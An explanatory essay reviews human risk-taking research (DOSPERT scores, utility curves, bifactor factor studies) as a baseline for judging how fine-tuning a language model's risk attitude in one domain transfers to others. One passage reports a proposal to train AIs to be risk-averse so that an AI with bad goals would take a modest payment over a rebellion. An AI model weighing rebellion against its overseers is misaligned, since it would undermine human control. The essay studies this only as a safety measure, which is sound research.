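# Human risk-taking across domains as a baseline for judging transfer in language models

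## Risk attitudes, domains and transfer

A risk attitude is a willingness to accept uncertainty about outcomes in exchange for a better outcome on average. Psychologists and economists have long measured risk attitudes in people, and much of their work concerns domains, the areas of life in which people take risks, such as finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social relations. A person's attitude can differ between domains. For example, an investor who puts everything into shares may still refuse to get on a motorcycle. Researchers have recently begun to train chosen risk attitudes into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The human measurements can therefore also serve as a baseline for judging how far training a model in one domain affects its risk attitudes in others.

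Suppose a developer trains a model on choices between a sure payment and a gamble with a higher average payoff, where the answer to imitate is always the gamble. Afterwards the model takes favourable gambles with money, as the developer intended. But it also leans further towards surgery than before when a user brings up an elective operation, and it is readier to recommend a mountain route in doubtful weather, although the training set included nothing about medicine or mountains. The model may have acquired one attitude to risk that it applies everywhere, which would make it more consistent than most people. Or it may have wrongly learned from the money examples to favour bold choices in general.

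Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained models on money lotteries and then gave them the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a questionnaire that scores risk-taking separately for each domain. The financial scores moved most, and the scores in other domains moved less. Judging whether those other scores still moved too much requires some expectation of how far they should move, and people are the obvious comparison.

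### Utility curves and the value of a gamble

A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A person's certainty equivalent for this gamble is the guaranteed sum they would find equally good. The person is risk-averse if that sum is below $50, risk-neutral if it is $50, and risk-seeking if it is above $50. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most income a person would give up to be rid of the risk. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013; first published in 1964) also calls it the "insurance premium", and buying insurance is probably the most familiar way of paying one.

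Economists usually explain these attitudes with a utility curve, which plots amounts of money against their utility, a number for how much each amount is worth to the person. The value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, rather than their average dollar amount. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve flattens as it rises and is called concave. The step from $0 to $50 then adds more utility than the step from $50 to $100, so the coin flip has a lower average utility than a sure $50, and the person prefers the sure $50. If the curve is a straight line, the two steps add equal utility and the person is neutral. If the curve steepens, it is called convex, and the second step adds more utility than the first, so the person prefers the gamble.

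Risk aversion in this sense can simply reflect extra resources being worth less and less, without any nervousness about uncertainty. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term this way. Its usual example is an AI that takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

To say how risk-averse someone is, one needs a particular curve. A common choice is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

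u(x) = −exp(−ax)

Here x is the amount of money and a is a positive number that sets how sharply the curve bends. The utilities come out negative, which does no harm, since only comparisons between them matter. (Forethought writes the same curve as 1 − exp(−ax), and adding 1 to every utility changes no choice.) Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the coin flip with a = 0.01 per dollar. The steps are:

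- The utility of $100 is −exp(−1), about −0.368.
- The utility of $0 is −exp(0), which is −1.
- The average of the two is about −0.684.
- The certainty equivalent c is the sure amount with that same utility, so −exp(−0.01c) = −0.684, which gives c = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38.

An agent with this curve takes the flip over a sure $37 but declines it for a sure $39, so its risk premium is about $12. An agent whose curve bends the other way at the same rate, u(x) = exp(0.01x), would value the flip at about $62. Dhoot and colleagues point out that the risk-averse agent still takes some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. Under the formula, that gamble's certainty equivalent is roughly $138.

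"Constant" in CARA means that the agent's risk aversion doesn't change with its wealth. An extra $1,000 before the flip multiplies every utility in the calculation by exp(−10), which cancels, so the agent makes the same choice. The main alternative is constant relative risk aversion, under which caution depends on the proportion of wealth at stake. Multiplying the agent's wealth and all the payoffs by ten then leaves its choices unchanged. Logarithmic utility is the best-known case.

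One problem with using the CARA formula across domains is that an agent's apparent caution depends on the size of the stakes. With a = 0.01, an agent values a coin flip for $1 at just under 50 cents, so it looks almost risk-neutral. The same agent values a coin flip for a million dollars at about $69, so it looks extremely cautious. If a model is more cautious about spinal surgery than about a small bet, the difference may therefore reflect only the higher stakes of surgery. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) addresses this by starting with an "anchor study" of purely numerical gambles over dollars and tokens. Once the researchers know how a model responds to expected value and to the spread of outcomes, they can look for what the domain itself adds.

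The other problem is that the coefficient a is 0.01 *per dollar*, which cannot be converted into an attitude towards years of life or a broken leg. An agent can have a nearly straight curve for money and a sharply bent one for health, and its choices can still fit one stable set of preferences. Coherence in this sense therefore does not require the same caution in every domain. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) defines a risk attitude as a stable disposition that holds across domains and governs how perceptions of danger turn into action. Separating perception from action is useful, because a person who climbs in bad weather may love risk or may just think the weather is fine. But including "across domains" in the definition assumes that risk attitudes are consistent across domains, which researchers have to test by measurement.

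### Fine-tuning and transfer

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by training an already trained model further. Narrow fine-tuning does this with examples of only one kind.

In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer supplies questions with written answers, and the model learns to imitate them as training adjusts its weights to make each token of the answer more probable. For a lottery question, the answer may be a single letter, A or B. In preference optimization, the trainer supplies a better and a worse response to each question, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that preference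 optimization operates on whole responses rather than individual tokens, and that it also shows the model what to avoid.

The older way to train on preferences is to first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people like, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If the original picked the gamble 30% of the time, the training objective measures how far the new model has moved from 30%, and passing 50% has no special importance.

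In the risk experiments, the "better" answers usually come from a formula. Wang and colleagues chose a target utility curve, computed the expected utility of both options in each lottery, and drew the label at random, with the higher-utility option more likely to win. For their baselines, Dhoot and colleagues used 1,000 worked answers for supervised fine-tuning and 600 pairs for DPO, where the rejected answer in each pair was the one with the highest expected value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that also targets the strength of a preference, by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, until the gap between its scores for the two options matches the gap that the target attitude implies. The paper's motive is delegation, because a model that chooses on someone's behalf serves its own objective instead of theirs if its risk attitude differs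 from theirs.

In the opening case, the model is trained only on choices about money, and many rules fit those choices. The model could learn to accept more risk for a better average, to accept more risk when only money is at stake, or to maximize expected value, which means always choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. If the gambles always contain percentages and the sure payments never do, "pick the option with a percent sign" fits as well. Out of a similar concern, Dhoot and colleagues built test questions that leave out parts of the usual format. All these rules score equally well in training and lead to different choices only in cases that the training did not include.

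Transfer is a change in behaviour in domains that the training examples did not cover. Success on new lotteries of the familiar type shows only that the model learned its task. Lotteries with larger stakes are a harder test, but they still involve money, so they don't test transfer to another domain. The models in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* learned caution at low stakes and kept at least part of it across 98 orders of magnitude. The same study also tested choices about GPU-hours (time on the chips that run AI), lives saved, and money for a user, and again found partial carry-over. Of these, lives saved is the clearest step into another domain.

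Whether a developer should welcome transfer depends on the purpose of the training, so the same amount of transfer could be desirable in one project and a defect in another. Forethought wants AIs to be risk-averse about resources as a safeguard. It reasons that an AI with bad goals would then choose a modest, likely payment over a rebellion that would probably fail. Training can't include astronomical stakes, so the plan works only if risk aversion learned at smaller stakes carries over to much larger ones. But if training an investment assistant also made it bolder about surgery, that would be a defect. It would be an example of overgeneralization, which is transfer to cases where the relevant facts, or the trainer's purpose, call for different behaviour.

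### Three claims about domain differences

"People's attitudes to risk differ between domains" can mean at least three things, and writers often use evidence for one as if it applied to another. The level claim is that people are, on average, more cautious in some domains than in others. The rank claim concerns whether people who are bolder than their peers with money are also bolder with their health. The causal claim is that changing someone's risk-taking in one domain changes it in another.

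A toy example shows the difference between average scores, rank order and transfer. Suppose three people score 6, 5 and 4 for financial risk-taking, and 4, 3 and 2 for health. The average is two points lower for health, but the ranking is the same. If the health scores are instead 4, 5 and 6, the average is the same in both domains but the ranking is reversed. We cannot tell from either set of scores how the first person's health score would change if a crash wiped out their savings and left them wary of shares.

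Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, use intelligence to illustrate the same distinction between level and rank. A bad night's sleep lowers test performance, and reasoning declines with age, but people's rank within their generation remains stable for decades. Their example concerns change over time, but the same logic applies across domains. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, explains that psychologists call a trait stable when people largely keep their rank, even if their levels change. The standard economic model makes a stronger assumption, that each person has a single utility curve over wealth, which should fix their level of caution as well as their rank, at least where only money is at stake.

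Two readers of the same data can disagree about whether risk preferences are general, because people may keep the same rank in risk aversion across domains while their overall level of caution changes. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) compared employees' choices across five kinds of insurance and a retirement account. They looked only at rank and let the overall level of caution vary freely between domains. They acknowledge that agreement in rank would not rule out the whole workforce being more cautious in one domain. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measures level in models, by testing how far a model is from risk neutrality overall and whether it switches between risk aversion and risk seeking as the domain changes. A single model has a level in each domain, but ranking it requires other models or people for comparison.

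The causal claim needs a different sort of evidence. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but surgically lengthening someone's arms would not lengthen their legs. Similarly, temperament or upbringing could make some people bolder than others in every domain, but changing their risk-taking in one domain could still leave it unchanged in the rest. Conversely, a shock could make everyone more cautious about everything by the same amount without changing how people rank relative to one another. Mata and colleagues cite the psychologist Lee Cronbach's division of the field into correlational work, which studies how people's behaviour varies across naturally occurring situations, and experimental work, which studies the effects of changes the researcher makes.

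Fine-tuning studies are experiments. The developer changes a model's behaviour in one domain and asks the same questions before and after to see whether its behaviour changes in others. Some of that change may come from the training process rather than its content, so a good study needs controls. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on a risk-averse character, one measure of preference strength fell in two of them, but no further than it did in control training, so they attributed the drop to the training method in general.

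The closest human counterpart to fine-tuning a model's risk attitude in one domain and testing it in others would be an experiment that makes people bolder with money and then checks how they treat their health. A correlation between domains describes people who are already bold with money, and it may not predict how people would behave after being made bolder. Correlating scores across many copies of a model fine-tuned towards different attitudes would not give a comparable figure, because every difference among the copies would come from the training and the correlation would reflect only its causal effect. People differ because of genes, upbringing, jobs and luck, and much of this affects several domains at once. A human correlation can therefore be sizeable even where changing people's attitude in one domain would not affect the others, so a benchmark that relies on it may allow a model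 more transfer than a person would show.

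## Measuring people's risk-taking by domain

Comparing people's risk-taking across domains requires a separate score for each domain, but older questionnaires often gave only a single score. The commonly used Choice Dilemma Questionnaire (1964) presents twelve dilemmas from different parts of life. In one, a man with a severe heart condition could have an operation that might cure or kill him, and the respondent picks the lowest chance of success that would justify it. Researchers add up the answers, so someone who is bold about money and timid about surgery can get the same total as someone with the opposite pattern. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) introduced DOSPERT in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* to score each domain separately.

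### From 101 activities to 30

Weber and colleagues started with 101 risky activities and asked 560 students at Ohio State University how likely they were to do each. They kept the ten activities in each domain whose ratings agreed best with the rest of that domain. After another round with 357 students, they settled on 40 items: eight each for health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, plus four for investing and four for gambling. They split finance because students treated investing and gambling differently, with scores on the two correlating at only 0.33.

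The 40 items suited American undergraduates better than other people. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presents a 30-item version for adults in general, with six items per domain. *The Domain-Specific Risk Taking Scale for Adult Populations* (Blais and Weber, 2009) describes the revision. Blais and Weber deleted eight of the 40 items, rewrote 27 and added 16, which left 48 to test and choose from. For example, they changed disagreeing with your father to disagreeing with an authority figure.

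Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each thing if they found themselves in that situation, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Because the question is hypothetical, people who have never skied can still answer an item about ski runs. A domain score is the sum of the six ratings in that domain, so it ranges from 6 to 42, although some researchers divide by six to return to the seven-point scale.

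The table gives the results for the 359 adults in Blais and Weber's 2006 study, about half of whom answered in French. The last column is Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how well the answers to a domain's six items agree. It approaches 1 when the items all measure the same thing with little random error.

| Domain | Sample item | Mean score | Standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Passing off somebody else's work as your own | 16.9 | 6.6 | 0.68 |
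| Financial | Betting a day's income at the horse races | 19.6 | 7.7 | 0.80 |
| Health/safety | Riding a motorcycle without a helmet | 20.6 | 7.4 | 0.66 |
| Recreational | Going down a ski run that is beyond your ability | 22.4 | 9.1 | 0.84 |
| Social | Speaking your mind about an unpopular issue in a meeting at work | 32.6 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Researchers can also ask respondents to rate how risky each of the same 30 activities seems and how much benefit they would expect from it. Both ratings run from 1 to 7, and respondents give a gut-level answer on risk instead of estimating a probability.

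### Perceived risk and the willingness to take it

Weber and colleagues use a regression to separate how much danger a person sees from how strongly it deters them:

likelihood = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The coefficient a is the change in the likelihood rating for each extra point of expected benefit, and b is the change for each extra point of perceived risk. The constant c sets the overall level. Researchers fit the equation to one person at a time, with each activity as one data point. (*Scoring Instructions for the DOSPERT Scale* words this step backwards, as regressing the risk and benefit ratings on likelihood, but the equation printed there has the right order.)

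Suppose an invented respondent, Maya, gives these ratings:

| Activity | Expected benefit | Perceived risk | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping in the wilderness | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Speaking up at a meeting | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Buying a speculative stock | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Skiing a run beyond her ability | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Driving without a seat belt | 2 | 6 | 2 |

She rates the stock and the ski run as equally beneficial, but she rates the ski run two points riskier and is one point less likely to do it, so b is −0.5. She rates the ski run and going without a seat belt as equally risky, but she rates the ski run two points more beneficial and is one point more likely to do it, so a is 0.5. With these values, every row gives c = 4. Real ratings never fit this exactly, so the regression finds the coefficients that fit best overall.

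Tom has the same three coefficients as Maya and expects the same benefit from the ski run, but he grew up in the mountains and rates its risk as 2. His likelihood rating is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5, or "somewhat likely", while Maya's is 3, or "somewhat unlikely". If he sees two points less danger than she does in each of the six recreational activities, his recreational score will be six points higher than hers, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Tom therefore looks clearly bolder on the ordinary score, even though he and Maya respond to perceived danger in exactly the same way.

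The invented coefficients are not far from real ones. In *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, Frey, Duncan and Weber (2022) fitted the equation to data from 3,123 American adults and got coefficients of 0.34 for expected benefit and −0.55 for perceived risk, with a constant of 4.54.

Maya and Tom have the same perceived-risk attitude, meaning their willingness to act given their own estimates of the risk and the benefit. Weber and colleagues measure this attitude with b, which is how strongly perceived risk deters a person. Frey and colleagues instead gave everyone the same a and b and let c vary from person to person. A high c means a person is readier to act than others who see the same risks and benefits. A person could be unusual on one measure and ordinary on the other.

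Sex differences are a real example of the same pattern. In Weber and colleagues' first sample, men rated themselves likelier than women to take risks in every domain except the social one, and saw less risk in those four domains. In a follow-up with 121 of the students that added benefit ratings, men also expected more benefit from the risky activities, again except for social risks. The regression coefficients did not differ significantly between men and women in any domain.

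Weber and colleagues also argue that perceived-risk attitude is more consistent across domains than risk-taking. They ran a separate regression for each student in each domain. Of the 116 students they could classify, 99 were averse to perceived risk in at least one domain and seeking in none, and 14 were neutral in every domain. The risk-taking scores looked much more mixed, with no students risk-averse in all five domains and four risk-seeking in all five.

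This comparison is uneven, however. For the ordinary scores, "averse" meant more than one standard deviation below the average student, so most students could not be averse at once. For perceived-risk attitude, it meant a significantly negative b, which every student could have. When Weber and colleagues checked whether students kept the same rank order of b across domains, they found no significant correlations. A student whom danger deterred more than most in financial matters was not reliably deterred more than most in recreation. Each b was based on only ten activities, so random error could have hidden a modest correlation. The results show that nearly everyone dislikes danger as they see it, but they don't establish a stable trait that distinguishes people. Weber and colleagues doubted that it would prove a very informative trait.

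The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Tom may ski because he thinks it is safe, or he may call it safe because he loves skiing. Students who expected more benefit from an activity tended to see less risk in it, with an average correlation of −0.46, although in the real world larger benefits usually come with larger risks. Weber and colleagues suspect that people's general feeling about an activity influences both ratings. If so, some of the effect that the regression attributes to perception comes from liking the activity, and Maya and Tom may differ in attitude after all.

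### What "no longer recommended" refers to

*DoSpeRT*, Elke U. Weber's page for her scale, marks an earlier form and an earlier procedure as "no longer recommended". The questionnaire's 30 items remain the same. The older procedure collected risk and benefit ratings as well as likelihood ratings, while the new one uses only the likelihood ratings and analyses them with a bifactor model.

A bifactor model treats each answer as a mixture of the person's general boldness, extra boldness specific to one domain, and error. It keeps the general and domain-specific parts uncorrelated. Under the old scoring, someone who is bold about everything gets a high score in every domain. The bifactor model gives that person a high general score, and a high health score only if they are bolder about health than their general boldness would predict.

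Old and new scores can therefore differ a great deal. Frey and colleagues found correlations from 0.36 to 0.96 between the traditional domain scores and their new counterparts. When they modelled the original health/safety items as one factor among five, that factor correlated at 0.94 with the new general factor but at only 0.33 with the new health factor. An increase in general boldness would raise nearly all the old domain scores but leave the new domain-specific ones unchanged. Anyone who gives the scale to people or a language model before and after some change therefore has to say which scoring they used.

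Frey and colleagues call the risk and benefit ratings obsolete because the general factor now measures a person's overall risk attitude. Their evidence is that this factor correlates at 0.7 with the personal constants (c) from the regression, which is strong but leaves about half of the variance unshared. Likelihood ratings alone cannot distinguish Tom from someone who sees all the dangers Maya sees and skis anyway, so the risk and benefit ratings are still needed for that. The plain domain scores also have a practical advantage, because Weber's page has norms for them from 3,124 people in the United States but lists the norms for the new scoring as forthcoming.

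### Reliability and validity

Comparing domains requires scores that stay fairly stable when people retake the test. The 121 students in Weber and colleagues' follow-up took the 50-item draft of the scale a month after their first session. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 for recreation, 0.75 for health and safety, 0.72 for ethics, 0.58 for social risks and only 0.44 for finance. The low financial correlation matters most for studies that train a model on financial choices. Weber and colleagues then rewrote several financial items, and the alpha for that domain rose from 0.69 to 0.84, so the current scale is probably more stable than the draft. The French translation is less reliable than the English original, with alphas of about 0.6 in three of the five domains.

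The same students reported how often they had recently done risky things of each kind. Their scores correlated strongly with these reports for ethics (0.74), health and safety (0.71) and recreation (0.64), but less so for finance (0.37) and social life (0.21). Weber and colleagues partly attributed the weaker correlations to short, unreliable lists of past behaviours in those two domains. They also had the students play a card game for real money, choosing five times between a safe pile and a risky one. The number of risky choices correlated at 0.28 with the financial score, 0.24 with the ethical score and 0.22 with the health and safety score. With so few students, those differences are too small to show that the financial score is more closely linked to risking money than the other two are.

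*A failed attempt to explain within subject variation in risk taking behavior* (Deck, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found that many people behaved quite differently across several paid tasks. Surveys of their domain-specific attitudes did not explain the differences. This is evidence against using a domain score to predict what someone will do in a particular experiment.

People also may not report their risk-taking honestly. Students who tried harder to make a good impression reported less risk-taking in ethics (a correlation of −0.51) and in health and safety (−0.34). Several health items cover behavior people may be embarrassed to admit, such as heavy drinking and unprotected sex. This may also be partly why the two domains are hard to separate. In a 2009 analysis of 382 adults, Blais and Weber found that most of the ethical and health items fell on a single factor, and they concluded that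 the scale needed new health/safety and social items.

Most of this evidence comes from people who volunteered for a survey or needed course credit. Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke (2006), in *Domain specificity in experimental measures and participant recruitment*, instead recruited people who take large risks in one area of life. They found that bungee jumpers, for example, could be quite cautious in other domains, such as finance. This shows that people who take large risks in one domain don't always do so in others, but risk-taking could still be moderately correlated across domains. If recreational and financial risk-taking correlated at 0.3, a group of bungee jumpers two standard deviations above the mean for recreation would average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for finance, and many of them would be below it.

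The health domain is also narrow, with items mostly about neglecting precautions such as seat belts, helmets and sunscreen. Rosman, Garcia and colleagues (2013) added six medical items in *DOSPERT+M*, including giving blood, joining a drug trial, donating a kidney to a stranger and having a knee replaced. They gave the longer questionnaire to 344 members of a representative US panel, each of whom completed two of the three kinds of rating. Willingness to take medical risks did not correlate significantly with the health/safety score (0.12). It correlated more strongly with social (0.41) and financial (0.33) risk-taking.

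The medical items correlated weakly with one another (alpha = 0.49), and Rosman and colleagues consider that alpha too low for practical use. Low reliability lowers correlations, but it can't explain the whole gap. The standard correction divides the correlation of 0.12 by the square root of the product of the two alphas (0.49 and 0.71), which raises it only to about 0.20. Not wearing a helmet and agreeing to surgery seem to be different kinds of risk. If training on money gambles made a model more favorable to elective surgery, as in the example at the start, DOSPERT's health score might not change at all.

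### How much people vary from one domain to another

In Blais and Weber's 2006 paper, risk-taking varied about seven times as much within participants as between them. The within-person variance (72.80) measures how far a person's five domain scores spread around that person's average, and the between-person variance (10.78) measures how much those averages differ across people. Blais and Weber conclude that respondents were more similar to other people than to themselves. These variances alone don't establish that a person's risk-taking in one domain barely predicts their risk-taking in another.

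That does not follow, because the model behind the figure has no term for the domains. Nearly everyone scores higher on the social items than on the ethical ones, and the model counts this shared difference as variation within each person. In the earlier toy example, three people all scored two points lower for health than for finance, so their order stayed the same. A model of this type would still estimate the variance between them as zero and attribute all the variation to differences within each person.

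Blais and Weber's published averages are enough to redo the calculation with the shared differences taken out:

- The five domain averages run from 16.9 to 32.6. Their variance is about 36.1, which is half of the 72.8.
- The other half, about 36.7, is variation in how individuals depart from the common pattern, together with measurement error.
- The between-person variance rises from 10.8 to about 18.0. To estimate it, the original model subtracts a fifth of the within-person variance from the spread of people's averages, as an allowance for chance, and the shared differences had made that allowance too large.
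- The ratio is now 36.7 to 18.0, or about two to one.

Some of the remaining variation is error. The alphas in the first table imply an average error variance of about 13.5, and subtracting it leaves 23.1, for a ratio of about 1.3 to one. This ratio is rough because alpha treats all inconsistency between items as error, though some of it reflects real differences in how a person feels about, say, camping and skydiving. Blais and Weber judged the effect of measurement error to be small because the result barely changed when they added noise with a variance of at most 1 to the scores. This check doesn't measure how much noise the scores already contained.

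The shared half doesn't establish much about levels of caution either, because the domain averages depend on which activities the scale includes. One of the six social items is admitting to a friend that your tastes differ, which is a mild risk. The same people would have had a lower social average on a scale that asked about insulting your boss.

Similar caution applies to the role of perceived risk. When Blais and Weber added the risk ratings to their model, the within-person variance fell by 59%, from 72.80 to 30.06. They take this as support for the view that people's risk-taking varies because the risks they perceive vary. But some of the drop again comes from the social items, which respondents generally rated as much less risky than the rest and said they were much more likely to do. That part of the drop would have appeared even if every respondent had perceived the same risks.

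The sevenfold figure therefore does not measure how unstable people's rank order is. A ratio of two to one would result if scores in different domains had an average correlation of about a third, and a ratio of 1.3 to one corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.4. People who take more risks than others in one domain do tend to take somewhat more in the rest.

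## How far people's risk attitudes agree across domains

The DOSPERT data imply an average correlation of roughly a third between domains, but that figure comes from a single questionnaire completed in one sitting. People who like to think of themselves as daring may give high ratings in all five domains for that reason alone. Researchers have therefore also compared different kinds of measures, such as paid gambles, reports of drinking and smoking, and the insurance people buy with their own money. Almost all the correlations they found were positive, but most were weaker than a third.

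### Factor analysis and the bifactor model

A study with 39 measures produces 741 correlations between pairs of measures, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce roughly the same correlations. It grew out of intelligence testing. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles, and psychologists summarise this overlap as a general factor of intelligence, g. A measure's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are related, and in the bifactor model it is their correlation.

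The bifactor model, which is also the basis of the new DOSPERT scoring, gives each measure one loading on a general factor and another on the factor for its own domain:

score = g × G + d × D + remainder

G and D are the person's general and domain-specific boldness, in standard deviations, and g and d are the measure's loadings on them. The remainder includes random error and anything specific to the measure. Because the factors are uncorrelated, two measures from different domains share only G, so their correlation is the product of their general loadings. Two measures from the same domain also share D, so their correlation also includes the product of their domain loadings.

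Suppose a researcher has two questionnaires about money and two about health, and each loads 0.5 on a general factor and 0.6 on a factor for its own domain.

- A money questionnaire and a health questionnaire correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The two money questionnaires correlate at 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.61.
- General boldness accounts for 25% of the variance in each questionnaire and domain boldness for 36%. The other 39% is unexplained.

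In practice, researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. Published results often give the general factor's share of the *explained* variance, which is easy to mistake for its share of the total variance. In this example, the general factor accounts for 25 of the 61 percentage points explained, or 41%, but general boldness accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on any one questionnaire.

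### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

The largest test of this kind is by Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. (Frey is also the first author of the 2022 DOSPERT study.) They gave 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, in Basel and Berlin, a daylong battery of 39 measures of three kinds:

- 22 propensity measures, which are questionnaire scores for how willing people say they are to take risks. They include the six domains of the original DOSPERT, as well as scales for sensation seeking and impulsivity.
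- 9 behavioural measures from eight tasks, seven of which paid real money. In some tasks people chose between lotteries. In another they pumped up a simulated balloon that earned more with each pump until it burst.
- 8 frequency measures, which are reports of actual risky activities such as smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling.

The researchers first controlled for age, sex and study centre, because young men tend to score high on many such measures, which would raise the correlations. After this adjustment, the propensity measures correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, the frequency measures at 0.18, and the behavioural measures at only 0.08. Correlations between different kinds of measure were 0.13 for propensity and frequency, 0.06 for propensity and behavioural, and 0.03 for frequency and behavioural.

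Two measures can be strongly related but weakly correlated if the relationship isn't linear. To check for this, Frey and colleagues ranked all 1,507 people on every measure and averaged each person's ranks within each kind of measure. These averages would run from first place to last if the measures of one kind agreed perfectly, and nearly all would fall near the middle if the measures had nothing in common. The standard deviation of the averages exceeded that of random rankings by about 116 places for the propensity measures, 62 for the frequency measures and only 32 for the behavioural tasks, where the resulting order looked almost random. We can therefore predict very little from someone's risk-taking in the balloon task about whether they will pick the risky lottery an hour later.

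The bifactor model gave much the same result. It had one general factor, which the researchers call R, and seven specific factors: health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work, and choices between lotteries. The model explained 31% of the variance between people on these measures. R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total variance, and the seven specific factors accounted for the other 12% or so. R appeared in many questionnaires and in several reports of real activities, but hardly at all in the behavioural tasks. For comparison, Frey and colleagues cite bifactor models that explain 50% of the variance in intelligence tests and 62% in measures of mental disorder.

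They also fitted a version with a stricter rule for including measures. Thirteen measures met the rule, none of them behavioural. This model explained 53% of the variance, and R accounted for half of that, or about 27% of the total. If the thirteen measures loaded equally on R, two from different domains would correlate at about 0.27, not far from the one-third average for DOSPERT.

#### Stability over six months

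A subsample of 109 people took the whole battery again six months later. Scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.68 for the average propensity measure, 0.65 for the average frequency measure and 0.46 for the average behavioural measure. The correlation for the general factor, R, was 0.85 (95% interval about 0.79 to 0.90), the second-highest among all the factors and measures. R is therefore clearly stable, though the sample is too small to show exactly how stable.

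A trait can be this stable even though the measures behind it correlate at only 0.20, largely because averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each measure. By a standard formula, the total of 22 measures that correlate at 0.20 has a reliability of about 0.85. But averaging can't create stability where there is none, and Frey and colleagues point out that combining several lottery tasks into one factor did little to raise its retest correlation.

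The specific factors were much less stable than R, and the researchers suggest that these factors may capture passing states that complement a lasting general trait. This interpretation is uncertain because each specific factor is estimated from fewer measures and only from the variation that R doesn't explain. It would therefore look less stable even if people's extra boldness about, say, recreation never changed.

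#### Why the tasks disagree

Noise partly explains the weak correlations. A measure whose scores correlate weakly when people retake it six months later cannot correlate strongly with any other measure. Applying the standard correction for unreliable measures to the average correlations raises them from 0.08 to about 0.17 between behavioural tasks, from 0.20 to about 0.29 between questionnaires, and from 0.06 to about 0.11 between a task and a questionnaire. When Frey and colleagues corrected every pair separately, the gap between the behavioural tasks and the other measures remained.

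They offer two further explanations. The tasks differ in format and in the thinking they require, so people may work out a new strategy for each one instead of relying on a settled preference. Or the usual payments may be too small for people to care about. The questionnaire results count somewhat against the second explanation, because people are paid nothing for their answers, yet the questionnaires agree better than the tasks do.

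The questionnaires may also agree too well, because they all collect people's descriptions of themselves and a mistaken self-image would affect every answer. The frequency measures have the same problem, since they are self-reports too. Frey and colleagues respond by citing research on impulsivity, in which people's questionnaire scores correlate at about 0.5 with acquaintances' reports of them, while behavioural tasks correlate with those reports at about 0.1. This is good evidence that self-descriptions contain real information, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.20 comes from real boldness and how much from self-image, particularly since acquaintances hear people describe themselves.

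### A general factor within DOSPERT

DOSPERT's designers built it to separate domains, so a general factor in its results is harder to dismiss as a product of the design. Highhouse, Nye and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of the Dospert*, fitted a bifactor model to 921 people's answers and found a general disposition to take risks alongside the domain factors. According to the summary of their results by Morgan, Reidy and Probst (2019), in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, the domain factors mostly better predicted outcomes close to their own subject. The health factor, for example, best predicted scores on a general health survey. The general factor better predicted counterproductivity, a broad outcome that doesn't belong to any single domain.

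In *Beyond money* (*PLOS ONE*, 2022), Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues gave the 40-item DOSPERT to 304 adults from Duke University and the surrounding town. They compared a model containing only the six original domains with a second-order model that added a general factor. In a second-order model, the general factor influences the domains, which in turn influence the answers, whereas in a bifactor model it influences the answers directly.

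The table shows how well four versions reproduced the correlations between the 40 items. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and near 0 for a model that fits no better than one assuming no items correlate. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. RMSEA measures average misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, so lower is better.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
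| Domains only | 740 | 0.56 | 0.092 |
| Domains and general factor | 734 | 0.87 | 0.049 |
| Domains only, modified | 731 | 0.67 | 0.080 |
| Domains and general factor, modified | 725 | 0.92 | 0.040 |

Adding the general factor made an enormous difference, but the domain-only model it was compared with was weak, as the degrees of freedom show. Forty items have 780 correlations among them, and estimating one loading per item leaves 740 degrees of freedom, which matches the first row. The domain-only model therefore did not estimate the 15 possible correlations between the six domains and must have fixed them at zero. This amounts to assuming that someone's boldness about gambling is unrelated to their boldness in investing. The comparison decisively refutes that assumption, which hardly anyone believes.

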